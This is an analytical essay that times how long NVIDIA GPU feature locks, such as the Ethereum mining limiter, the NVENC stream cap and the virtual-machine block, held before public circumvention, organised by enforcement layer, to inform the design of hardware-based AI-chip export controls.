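# How long GPU feature locks held, by enforcement layer, and what this suggests for AI-chip controls

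## GPU feature locks and the layers that enforce them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Companies first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, and today the same or closely related chips also train and run AI models. Because a new design is expensive, makers sell one chip in several products at different prices, and they often use a feature lock to block something the chip could do on the cheaper ones. The lock may restrict a function, such as a way of drawing lines; a speed, as NVIDIA's limiter on Ethereum mining did; or a number of uses, such as how many video streams a card will encode at once. Buyers have the card in their possession and can spend as long as they like trying to defeat the lock. Hobbyists have been doing so for about 25 years.

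NVIDIA is the example with the longest record. For years it sold three lines: GeForce for games, Quadro for professional workstations and Tesla for computing in data centres. It dropped the Quadro name in 2020 (AnandTech, *More On NVIDIA Quadro Brand Retirement*, 2020) but kept selling separate gaming and professional cards. Its annual filing for fiscal 2026 still describes one underlying architecture that serves several markets through different software. An architecture is a family of designs, and some data-centre chips have no gaming twin. Many workstation cards did have a cheaper gaming twin, though, and the locks people tried to break were on those cheaper cards.

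### Why a vendor locks a chip it has already made

The practice is older than GPUs. In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that was 50 percent slower than its existing model. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), *PC Magazine* found that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips in the cheaper one that slowed it down. The slower printer therefore presumably cost IBM slightly more to build. The economists Deneckere and McAfee (1996) named the practice in *Damaged Goods* and explained that a manufacturer may damage some of its products so that it can charge different customers different prices. They added that this can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses.

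An example with invented numbers shows how selling a locked card can benefit both the vendor and its customers. Suppose two gamers would each pay $500 for a card and one engineer would pay $2,000. With a single product, the vendor earns most by charging $2,000 and selling only to the engineer, since selling to all three at $500 would bring in $1,500. The vendor then adds a locked version at $500. The gamers never use the locked features, so the card is still worth $500 to them. The locked card is worth $700 to the engineer, who would come out $200 ahead by buying it, so the vendor can charge at most $1,800 for the full card. The vendor's income rises from $2,000 to $2,800, the engineer saves $200, and the gamers get cards they would not otherwise have bought. This pricing works only while the lock holds. If it breaks, the engineer can buy the $500 card and save another $1,300.

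McAfee's *Pricing Damaged Goods* shows that selling the worse version is unprofitable when every customer values it at the same proportion of the full product. If the gamers and the engineer both thought the locked card was worth 60 percent of the full one, the two-card scheme above would bring in $1,700, less than the vendor gets by selling only the full card. So a vendor looks for features that one group needs and the other barely uses.

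NVIDIA (2003) listed the differences between its Quadro and GeForce cards in a technical brief. Quadro cards drew antialiased lines (lines with smoothed edges) in hardware, which matters to engineers who work with wireframe models. They supported overlay planes and a form of stereo display that GeForce cards lacked. They also accelerated up to eight "clip regions", the rectangles into which overlapping windows divide a picture, while GeForce cards accelerated only one. NVIDIA's reason was that games don't open many windows.

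It is unclear whether the GeForce chips lacked these circuits or NVIDIA withheld them. The brief, which was also sales material for the more expensive line, says that one driver supported the whole range but warns readers not to conclude that the products were all the same. Writing about the earlier Quadro and Quadro2 cards, the hardware site Guru3D attributed the differences to memory size, clock speed and the identification number that the card reports. The two accounts could both be right because they cover different generations, but they overlap on antialiased lines. The brief presents these as a hardware advantage of Quadro, while Guru3D describes them as a hardware capability that the driver turned off on other boards.

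### One request, from program to circuit

When an engineer's drawing program needs to draw a smooth line, it calls OpenGL, a standard set of drawing commands. The call goes to the driver, the vendor's software that runs on the host computer and operates the GPU. The driver turns the call into instructions for the card. Code on the card prepares and manages the chip, and circuits in the chip draw the line. The request can fail at any of these stages.

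The driver is the earliest place a lock can be enforced. In the case Guru3D describes, NVIDIA's driver read the card's device ID, computed an internal capability code from it, and used that code to select how to optimise its work and which hardware functions to switch off. So on a GeForce, a request to draw a smooth line quickly never reached the circuit that could have handled it. To change this, an owner has to edit a file on their own computer.

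A device-ID strap is a resistor on the circuit board, or a stored setting, that determines which product the card identifies itself as. It is an unusual enforcement layer because it only identifies the card and doesn't block anything itself. It still counts as one because an owner who changes the strap can make the driver treat the card as the more expensive product without modifying the vendor's software.

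Firmware is code that runs on the graphics card itself, including the video BIOS, which starts the card, and programs for small processors inside the GPU. Firmware now does more of the work than it used to. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, part of the manual for its Linux driver, describes a "GPU System Processor" that takes over start-up and management tasks the driver used to perform on the computer's main processor. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes an NVIDIA note describing a driver split between the host and the card, supported from the Turing generation onwards. HotHardware's *Why NVIDIA Just Quietly Unlocked A GPU Feature* gives NVIDIA's example of a task that could move to the card, command validation, which checks the memory addresses in each command. That check is unrelated to product tiers, but a processor that inspects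 commands before they run could also refuse them, and to remove such a refusal the owner would have to replace the code on the card, because patching the software on the host would not be enough.

Whether they can do so depends mostly on signatures. A signature is a number that the vendor computes from the firmware with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the secret key. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes the check fail. Signed firmware is firmware that the chip accepts only with the vendor's signature. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a newer NVIDIA start-up sequence in which the driver gives a security processor the firmware's location, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. Because the key arrives with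 the firmware, a chip in this position also needs a fixed record of the correct key. Otherwise an owner could make a new pair of keys and sign any firmware.

The first piece of code also has to be checked, and the owner could replace the checker if it were ordinary software. On NVIDIA's "Falcon" control processors, the hardware verifies the signature on the most trusted code, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. A program at that level, stored alongside the video BIOS, then verifies other firmware after each GPU reset, as the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains for cards up to the Ampere generation. In September 2014, NVIDIA told the developers of Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for its cards, that from the Maxwell generation some of the chip's functions would be open only to firmware NVIDIA had signed. The notice,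 *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, said that the list of restricted functions was short but expected to grow, and that the decision would probably be unpopular.

A valid signature proves where the code came from and that nobody has altered it, but signed code can still contain a mistake that lets a GPU's owner bypass the lock without the signing key.

The last place the request can be blocked is in the silicon. A fuse is a one-time setting that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip. It can disable a block of circuits, leaving nothing to carry out the request. Undoing that would require the owner to alter the inside of the chip, which takes laboratory equipment and may well destroy the chip.

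### Refused, disabled and absent features

When a card won't do something, a buyer can't tell from that alone what is limiting it. A driver or firmware may be blocking a working circuit. The maker may have disabled the circuit during manufacture, for example with a fuse, or left it out of the design.

Intel's 486SX processor, a cheaper version of the 486DX, went through two of these states. Some early versions contained a disabled mathematical coprocessor and the others had none, according to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The glossary is weak evidence about manufacturing, and its writers plainly disliked the product. The official upgrade for both versions was a complete 486DX in different packaging, which switched off the old chip instead of unlocking it.

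An owner who managed to revive a disabled circuit might still get wrong results from it, because the circuit may have been faulty from the start. Chips often leave production with a faulty section, and a maker can turn that section off and sell the chip as a lower model. When demand for the lower model exceeds the supply of faulty chips, the maker may turn off good sections too.

If someone breaks a lock and the feature works, that is good evidence that the circuit was there all along. We can infer much less from the absence of a break, which could mean that the lock is strong, the circuit is missing or nobody cared enough to try. It would be a mistake to count a missing circuit as a lock that has held, because there was nothing to unlock.

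### Settings in one layer, refusals in another

Many locks span more than one layer. The GeForce restriction that Guru3D described stored its setting in the card's device ID, and the driver enforced it. An owner could bypass it by changing the ID so that the driver identified the card as a Quadro, or by changing the driver so that the ID no longer mattered. Alexey Nikolajchuk, who programmed the RivaTuner tuning utility, wrote a patch for NVIDIA's drivers that left the card itself unaltered. Guru3D reported large gains in professional 3D programs with the patch.

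An owner can break a GPU feature lock by changing either the setting or the code that acts on it, so the lock is only as strong as the weaker of the two. A permanent fuse adds little if an ordinary driver reads it and enforces the lock, because the owner can patch the driver. Signed firmware may be impossible to alter, but it also adds little if it reads the setting from a resistor, because the owner can change the resistor.

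A lock that makes one decision in two parts is only as strong as the weaker part. A lock with two separate checks that can each block the feature, such as one in the driver and another in signed firmware, is stronger than its weaker check because the owner has to defeat both. Vendors can describe either arrangement as protection in several layers.

### Copyable breaks

Finding a break and using it also take different amounts of work. Nikolajchuk had to work out how the driver made its decision, but everyone after him only had to apply a patch and change a few settings. This is a copyable break, meaning that once one person has found it, others can apply it with almost no work. If discovery takes an amount of work *D* and applying the break to each card takes *c*, then opening *n* cards takes *D* + *nc*, and for a patched driver *c* is close to zero.

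| Layer | What an owner would have to change | What the next owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Software on the host computer | Install the same patch |
| Device-ID strap | A resistor, or a stored setting | Repeat the soldering, or copy the setting |
| Unsigned firmware | Code stored on the card | Load the same file on the same model |
| Signed firmware | The signature check, or a flaw in code that passes it | Reuse the flaw if software alone can reach it; otherwise work on each card |
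| Silicon | The inside of the chip | Repeat the work on every chip |

Having to physically modify every card is a real obstacle for a hobbyist with no soldering iron, but less of one for a company with thousands of cards. If each card takes half an hour, ten thousand cards take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one technician's time. That labor would cost little compared with ten thousand AI chips.

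### The question for AI chips

Some proposals would have AI chips enforce rules on their owners, including unwilling ones. They rely on what *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI chips or related hardware to report on, verify or limit their use. One of the more restrictive is offline licensing, under which a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes delivering it by firmware update. Congress has been working on a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs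 on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the act was set to go into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, and does not direct the department to require a kill switch. NVIDIA had argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that controls able to disable a GPU remotely would be a gift to hackers, though by December it was requiring some foreign cloud companies to run its tracking software. Tracking and licensing are both hard to secure because, as CNAS concedes, makers of commercial mechanisms don't usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. This raises the question of where such a control would have to sit to last as long as the chip is worth using.

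## When a lock counts as broken: rules and a worked example

To compare enforcement layers, we measure how long each lock held, from the first sale of a locked product to the first public, working circumvention. This definition can be hard to apply. Our worked example is NVIDIA's limiter on Ethereum mining, which the trade press followed closely from February 2021 to October 2022. NVIDIA revised the limiter twice, switched it off once by accident and finally removed it on purpose, while outsiders broke it in stages. Depending on the choices made below, it held for 18 days, about three months, just under a year or more than 14 months.

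### How the limiter worked

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency. Until September 2022, it paid "miners", people whose computers helped validate its transactions by running huge numbers of trial calculations called hashes. GPUs did this well, and by early 2021 miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any. A GPU's hash rate is the number of hashes it completes each second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

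NVIDIA put the limiter in the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that went on sale on 25 February 2021. The company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), said the card's drivers would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50 percent. It also introduced a separate line of cards for professional miners.

Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because its speed depends on how fast the card can fetch data from memory, and nearly all of those fetches go to random addresses. Games and even other computing work behave differently, as AnandTech's Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060 Ti*. The limiter also checked for signs of a mining rig, such as a narrow connection to the computer or no monitor attached. It let mining start at full speed and then slowed it. One miner's RTX 3060 began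 at 41.5 MH/s and soon settled at about 26, according to HotHardware's *No, NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Limiter Hasn't Been Hacked*. Other testers measured about 22.

NVIDIA told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then clarified that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS stopped people from removing it, as Windows Central reported in *Supposedly unhackable RTX 3060 allegedly hacked to improve crypto mining* (2021). The company gave few technical details.

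### When the clock starts

A lock's holding time starts when buyers can first get a product with the lock in it. NVIDIA announced the limiter on 18 February, a week before anyone could buy a card. Counting from the announcement would turn an 18-day holding time into 25 days. An extra week matters much more for a lock that lasts weeks than for one that lasts years.

Using the model's original release date can cause a much larger error. NVIDIA began selling the RTX 3080 without a limiter in September 2020. It later added one only to newly made cards, which began shipping in late May 2021. Counting from September 2020 would include eight months in which the lock didn't exist.

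A revised lock is timed separately, for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* distinguishes three versions of the limiter. The original RTX 3060 had version 1. Version 2 came with revised RTX 3060 cards from mid-May 2021 and with the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti from the end of that month. Version 3 came with the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 in 2022. Buyers couldn't easily tell the versions apart, because NVIDIA didn't label the revised RTX 3060 any differently and the boxes of later cards said only "LHR", for Lite Hash Rate. The start dates are also vague, so the intervals for version 2 have to be ranges.

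### What counts as a working break

A break has to be public, so that an ordinary owner could get it. It also has to work, meaning someone other than the person claiming it has measured the result on a locked card doing what the lock restricts.

Without that last condition, the limiter would have counted as broken on 10 March 2021, after 13 days. An anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of eight RTX 3060 cards that appeared to be mining Ethereum at about 45 MH/s each, and several outlets reported a Chinese hack. The cards were mining Conflux, another currency, which the limiter didn't restrict. The account's owner admitted the mistake, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's unhackable GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate limiter may not have been hacked after all* (2021).

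A worse false alarm came in February 2022, when a program called "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker" was advertised as restoring full speed by modifying the card's firmware. It unlocked nothing and infected users' computers with malware, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia RTX LHR Mining Unlocker Is Malware*. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer had both written about the program and warned readers against it a day later, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Utility promising to restore mining performance on Nvidia GPUs actually malware* (2022). Dating the break from the early headlines would put the full unlock of version 2 about ten weeks too early. A threat to publish a bypass doesn't count as a break either, because owners can't use the bypass until it is released. This rule excludes the statement by the hackers who stole NVIDIA data in early 2022 and said they might publish one.

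The real break came on 15 March 2021. The Japanese site PC Watch reported that NVIDIA's own driver 470.05, a test version for developers, lifted the limit when combined with a special BIOS. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase then found that the driver was enough by itself. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes the kind of test such a claim needs. The reviewers measured just under 22 MH/s on one card, changed only the driver, and measured just under 42 MH/s. The miner's card in HotHardware's report had also started at about 42 MH/s before the limiter slowed it, so that was probably the card's full speed at normal settings.

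NVIDIA had released the driver a few days earlier, and some owners may have been mining at full speed before anyone wrote about it. The date of the first public report is still the better one to use because we can usually find it, while for most breaks nobody knows when the first private success happened.

The time to the first public break is an upper limit on how long a lock kept out the most capable attackers, because they may have broken it earlier in private. A mining program called NBMiner partly broke the limiter in August 2021. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) called it the first public miner to do so and noted that private mining groups had already claimed workarounds. Nobody outside those groups could check the claims, but if they were true, the limiter held for less time against those groups than against everyone else.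 This matters for AI chips because an owner with thousands of them would have every reason to keep a break secret.

### Partial breaks

NBMiner raised locked cards from 50 percent of full speed to between 68 and 70 percent. Describing this as "up to 70 percent restored" makes the break sound larger than it was, because the locked cards already ran at 50 percent. A fairer measure is the share of the *withheld* performance that a break gives back. If a locked card runs at a fraction *l* of full speed and the break raises it to *s*, that share is (*s* − *l*) / (1 − *l*). For NBMiner's upper figure of 70 percent, the share is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 40 percent.

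Results on a single card could be lower. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) cites a test in which an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 to 40.5 MH/s. An unlocked card of that model reaches about 60 MH/s, so the owner recovered roughly 35 percent of the hashrate the limiter had removed.

The cards did not reach full mining speed until 7 May 2022, when NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that its program could completely unlock some of them. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) gives the date. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that testers confirmed the claim on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 MH/s, up from 85 to 88 with earlier software. Some owners of other models reported no improvement.

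Each lock therefore needs two dates, one for the first partial break (with the share of performance it restored) and one for the first full break. Using only the full break makes version 2 look about four times as durable as using the partial one. Neither date is right for every purpose. NVIDIA wanted miners to stop buying gaming cards, and a partial break defeats that goal once a card earns enough from mining to be worth buying again, whatever share of performance was restored.

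Some miners used the idle part of their cards to mine a second currency alongside Ethereum. This doesn't count as a break under these rules because the Ethereum limit didn't change, although PC Gamer described it as circumventing the limiter.

A break can also restore full speed only under certain conditions. Driver 470.05 worked only on a computer's primary card, and only with a display connected. On any other card the limiter cut in after a few minutes, as Notebookcheck explained in *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*. It was also a Windows driver, and industrial miners mostly used Linux. The lock was therefore broken after 18 days for a gamer with one card, but it still held for companies with racks of cards, which were the buyers able to buy a shop's entire stock. Linux users got a partial public break in August 2021 and a full one in May 2022, which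 Neowin reported in *nbminer brings 100 nvidia lhr unlock to linux for the first time*.

The NiceHash program also ran only on Windows at first and initially did nothing for the two version 3 cards, according to Cibean in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Because version 3 is timed separately, the announcement still counts as a full break of version 2.

### When the vendor repairs the lock

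NVIDIA took driver 470.05 off its website within days, but by then people had uploaded copies elsewhere. The driver had no expiry date, so an RTX 3060 bought in February 2021 could keep using it indefinitely despite the removal.

Changing the cards worked better. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or newer, so they rejected 470.05, which was older despite its higher number. Smith (2021) reported the change in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. He thought NVIDIA had probably blown a fuse in the new chips to make them reject older BIOS versions, which would let the newer BIOS require a newer driver.

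These two repairs suggest a simple test of whether an owner can keep using the broken version. If so, the lock still counts as broken from the original date. If the vendor starts selling cards that won't run the broken version, the lock on those cards gets a new start date, and the result for the old cards doesn't change.

Under the same test, the break of 7 May still counts despite NVIDIA's later repair, because owners could avoid the repair by not installing it. The repair came in driver 512.95, released in late May 2022, which cut mining speed back to about half. Keen miners would probably stay on the previous driver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack*, though they would miss out on improvements for new games. The repair seems to have held for a while. In the release notes for NebuTech's *NBMiner v42.0*, the developer said that the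 unlock worked on all earlier drivers but not on the 515 series or newer.

For version 3, mining programs offered about 90 percent of full speed by 17 May 2022, according to Kryptex's *Changelog* (2022), two days before NiceHash announced the same thing. This restored 80 percent of the withheld performance. The table uses 15 May for "mid-May" 2021 and 21 to 31 May for "late May". It counts version 3 from 1 January 2022, the earliest day its cards could have gone on sale.

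| Milestone | Date | Days since the first RTX 3060 went on sale | Days since that version went on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 470.05 lifts the limit on a single card | 15 March 2021 | 18 | 18 |
| NBMiner reaches about 70% of full speed | 15 August 2021 | 171 | 76 to 92 (version 2) |
| NiceHash announces full speed | 7 May 2022 | 436 | 341 to 357 (version 2) |
| Mining programs reach about 90% on version 3 | 17 May 2022 | 446 | at most 136 (version 3) |

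The 436-day figure is the most favorable to NVIDIA, because it leaves out the company's own mistake and the partial break and counts time continuously across two versions of the lock. The 18-day figure is also flawed, because it describes a driver that was no use to a mining company. The later comparison of layers needs one entry per version, so the limiter has three. Version 1 held for 18 days. Version 2 held for about 11 to 13 weeks before a partial break and 49 to 51 weeks before a full one. Version 3 held for less than 20 weeks before a partial break.

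### Withdrawn and unbroken locks

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining to validate transactions. About a month later NVIDIA released drivers that no longer applied the limiter on any card, according to *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022). PC Gamer tried the new Windows driver with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that uses nearly the same algorithm, and saw an RTX 3080 Ti go from 75 to over 103 MH/s (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

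The effect on the card was the same as in March 2021, when an NVIDIA driver also lifted the limit. But NVIDIA was still trying to enforce the limit in March and had stopped by October. When a company withdraws a lock, we stop timing it but don't count it as broken, because nobody defeated it and we can't know how much longer it would have lasted.

Version 3 may be an example. The best result that Tom's Hardware and Kryptex reported in May 2022 was 90 percent of full speed. If nobody recovered the remaining 10 percent before the withdrawal, version 3 counts as unbroken at full speed, and its holding time is only a minimum.

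Locks that are still unbroken are easy to mishandle when calculating how long locks typically last. In an invented example, one lock broke after one year, another broke after two, and a third is still unbroken after ten. Leaving out the third lock gives an average of 1.5 years, which is far too low because it omits the strongest lock. Counting it as broken on the day of the check gives 4.3 years, which is still only a minimum. The median is safer here because it is two years regardless of when, or whether, the third lock breaks.

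The minimum lifetime of an unbroken lock should count only the time when people were still trying to break it. Ethereum's switch to proof of stake removed the reason to attack the limiter, so the count for an unbroken version 3 should end on 15 September 2022, not at NVIDIA's withdrawal a month later. That leaves at most 257 days of evidence. Even that is probably too many, because mining had been getting less profitable for much of that year and the effort to break the limiter was presumably falling too. Some version 3 cards with old drivers may still have a working limit, but its survival since the switch is not evidence of its strength.

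The duration of every unbroken lock is given as "at least" a certain length, counted up to the last date checked or the date when the motive to break it disappeared, whichever came first. There should also be evidence that the locked feature exists, since, as explained earlier, the circuits may be missing. The limiter clearly meets this requirement, because NVIDIA's own drivers eventually let the cards run at full speed.

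### Who broke it, and whether a mistake counts

Each break also needs a code for whoever made it possible, who is often not the person who announced it. The categories are the vendor, hobbyists and researchers, companies, and thieves or insiders. PC Watch first reported that driver 470.05 lifted the limit, and two German sites found that nothing else was needed, but the code is "vendor" because NVIDIA wrote, signed and published the driver. The company said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

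It is debatable whether this counts as a circumvention. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's potentially having another crack at its unhackable RTX 3060 mining limiter* pointed out that, in some ways, nobody had yet proved NVIDIA wrong about hackers, since NVIDIA itself had undone the limiter. The point has some merit, because the 18 days don't measure how hard the handshake was to defeat. If NVIDIA had been more careful with one test driver, version 1 might have lasted until August 2021 or later.

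I think most readers would agree that the case for counting it is stronger when the question is how long a lock holds against an owner with physical access to the card.

We count a vendor's mistake as a break, code it as the vendor's, and list the first outside break next to it. Owners who installed NVIDIA's driver 470.05 got full speed, whoever was at fault. Vendors also keep releasing software for years after they sell a chip, so the chance of a bad release is part of how strong a lock is. Coding 470.05 as the work of hobbyists would be a bad error, because it would suggest that amateurs had beaten the handshake in less than three weeks. The first break of the limiter that didn't come from NVIDIA itself was NBMiner's in August 2021 (Alderson, 2021, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR graphics cards receive a 40% crypto mining performance boost*).

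NiceHash's break gets the company code. Kryptex's log lists full unlocks by other developers soon after, in NBMiner on 10 May 2022, T-Rex on 11 May and GMiner on 12 May. These developers may have copied NiceHash or finished their own work. After nearly a year without a public full unlock, miners had four within a week.

### Which layer the limiter belongs to

NVIDIA's description of the handshake named the driver, the firmware and the silicon, so the limiter could be classified under any of those layers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) concluded from driver 470.05 that the limiter was purely a driver lock. The later history mostly supports this. Changing the driver lifted the limit in March 2021, brought it back in May 2022 and removed it for good that October. Tyson's *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (2021) reports that HardwareLuxx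 found the special BIOS unnecessary and slower than the standard one, at 35 MH/s against 41.

"Purely" goes too far, though, because the card checked signatures on the BIOS and the driver, so owners couldn't simply edit the driver as Nikolajchuk had done for GeForce cards years before. Driver 470.05 passed because its signature was genuine, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The driver may also have been switching off a limit that something on the card applied. NVIDIA never published enough to rule that out.

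Listing the limiter under either firmware or the driver distorts the comparison a little. Listing it under firmware would make signed firmware look as if it had failed in 18 days, when nobody had forged a signature or altered any code on the card. Driver locks look stronger than they are if the limiter is counted among them, because signature checks on the card protected this driver from editing and ordinary drivers have no such protection. The driver is still the better category because NVIDIA could turn the limit on and off there, but the entry needs a note about the signature checks.

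## Locks enforced in the driver

Unlike the mining limiter, most driver locks have no signature check on the card to protect them. The driver reads the card's identity, looks up which features that product is allowed to use, and blocks the rest. The code that does this is stored on the owner's disk.

The owner is the administrator of the host computer and can replace any of those files. Windows normally loads only drivers with an approved signature, but the owner controls the operating system too. The owner also does not need to know much about the GPU, because finding the instruction that compares the card's ID with a list and changing the result can be enough. NVIDIA has published the source code for part of its Linux driver since 2022, and its installation notes tell advanced users how to build that part themselves.

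NVIDIA defends these locks mainly by releasing new drivers. A patch usually works on only one version, so somebody has to redo it for the next. Owners can stay on an old driver, but it won't support newer cards.

### SoftQuadro

SoftQuadro, Alexey Nikolajchuk's patch for GeForce owners, is the oldest break in this group. The first GeForce went on sale in October 1999, and the first Quadro followed soon after. SoftQuadro probably dates from 2001, because early users ran it on GeForce2 cards, which came out in 2000, with version 12.40 of NVIDIA's driver. If so, the driver check went 15 to 26 months without a public patch. Owners had already bypassed the lock by soldering their boards to change the device ID, according to Warp2Search.

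Tech ARP's *NVIDIA GeForce To Quadro Soft-Mod Guide* put Quadro prices at two to five times those of the equivalent GeForce cards, so the potential saving was large. The patch's benefits varied widely. One early user scored about twice what he would have expected from his GeForce in an industrial-design test, while another needed a full day to find a benchmark that showed any difference. Both reports are believable because the locked functions mattered only to certain professional programs. Warp2Search warned that the patch would slightly slow games that used OpenGL. No patch could add the extra memory that some Quadro cards had.

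SoftQuadro needed regular upkeep. Guru3D's *SoftQuadro 4* extended it to the GeForce4 Ti, with drivers from the 27 series up to 41.03. Nikolajchuk later got it working with 42.51, but a user who moved on to 43.51 had trouble in the modelling program Maya until he went back to an earlier driver. Any change to the driver code that the patch edited could have caused such problems, so NVIDIA may not have been trying to stop the patch.

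### The cap on video encoding

NVIDIA's cards contain a separate circuit, NVENC, that compresses video. Tom's Hardware's *Hack Boosts Video Encoding For Nvidia's Consumer GPUs* explained that consumer cards have the same encoding hardware as data-centre boards, which can handle tens of streams at once. NVIDIA limited the consumer cards to three streams.

A patch called nvidia-patch removes the limit. It was public by July 2018, when a reply to Veeramachaneni (2018), *Failed creating CUDA context for NVENC*, recommended it to the owner of a card that allowed about two sessions. It may be older, because Ecosyste.ms' *nvidia-patch* lists a copy of the project created in July 2016, though that copy may not have held a working patch then. NVENC first appeared in 2012, so the limit held for at most about six years and possibly much less.

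The same reply attributed the cap to firmware limits. That is probably wrong, because the patch removes the cap by changing only software on the host computer.

*Nvenc Session Limit Bump* reports that on Windows the patch at first lifted the cap for only one type of encoding session, so jantenhove wrote a separate program to cover the rest. Removing the cap doesn't make the encoder faster, so all the extra streams share the same circuit. *nvidia-patch* also describes a second patch for NvFBC, a screen-capture function that NVIDIA withheld from consumer cards.

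NVIDIA has relaxed this lock but not removed it, raising the limit on GeForce cards from two sessions to three, then to five in 2023 and eight in 2024. Volunteers have adapted the patch to many driver versions, and an undated listing, awesome.facts.dev's *nvidia-patch*, shows a change made 11 days before the listing.

### The refusal to start inside a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Some Linux users run Windows this way and give it a whole graphics card (GPU passthrough), mostly to play games. In late May 2014 NVIDIA released driver 337.88, which stopped working if it detected that it was running under KVM, the virtualization system built into Linux.

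This lock arrived in a driver update for cards that people already owned, so its duration should be measured from the driver's release rather than the first sale of a card. It held for about a week. Alex Williamson, an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, posted a patch for QEMU, the program that simulates the rest of the computer, on 1 June and a revised version the next day. Williamson explained in *kvm* (2014) that the driver loaded normally once QEMU hid the signature that identifies KVM. Owners who didn't want to compile QEMU themselves had to wait until August for version 2.1.

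Williamson did not modify NVIDIA's driver. The check still ran, but it no longer detected a virtual machine. A driver can detect one only from information the computer provides, and here the whole computer was software under the owner's control.

NVIDIA called the block an unintentional bug and said it had no plans to fix it, according to a page by Williamson quoted in *Nvidia GPU passthrough and code 43 errors* (jude, 2015). That explanation is hard to believe given what followed. *Code 43 for GTX 660* (Hattemer, 2015) shows that by November 2015 users were trying a second disguise from the newest QEMU, and one of them still got the error. By July 2016 the recommended workaround involved several settings, which Williamson confirmed in *NVIDIA GPU Passthrough to Win10* (2016). The driver also compared the card with a list of models approved for virtual machines, according to Looking Glass'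 *NVIDIA Driver Error/Device Manager Error Code 43*, and an accidental fault wouldn't normally come with a list of exempt products.

NVIDIA dropped the block on 30 March 2021 with driver 465.89. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* noted that GeForce chips had always been capable of passthrough. The next day, Kővágó (2021) reported in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine* that the new driver worked with a GTX 980, a card from 2014, after the disguise was removed from the virtual machine. But two weeks later, Yen (2021) replied on the same mailing list that installing the driver on a GTX 1050 Ti froze the virtual machine.

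The block had existed for almost seven years, and owners could bypass it for nearly all of that time, though they had to keep adjusting their workaround.

### Sharing one GPU among several virtual machines

When NVIDIA allowed passthrough on GeForce cards, it kept a related lock. A GeForce card could now serve one virtual machine, but sharing a card among several still required a professional one, according to NVIDIA's note in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*. NVIDIA calls its card-sharing product vGPU.

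By then a hobbyist, named in Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* as Jonathan Johansson, had already started working to bypass the lock. The first lines of his project, *vgpu_unlock* (2021), date from 28 January 2021. His description said that some GeForce and Quadro cards share a physical chip with NVIDIA's Tesla data-centre cards, so only software enforced the lock. In late February it still described the tool as "very untested". Within a few months the press was reporting that the tool worked.

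The driver checks a card's PCI device ID to determine whether it may use vGPU, according to International Business Times. *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*, from Tom's Hardware, says the tool replaces that ID with the ID of a supported card that has the same features. The swap happens in software on the host, and the card still reports its real ID, so the tool bypassed the driver's check without altering a strap.

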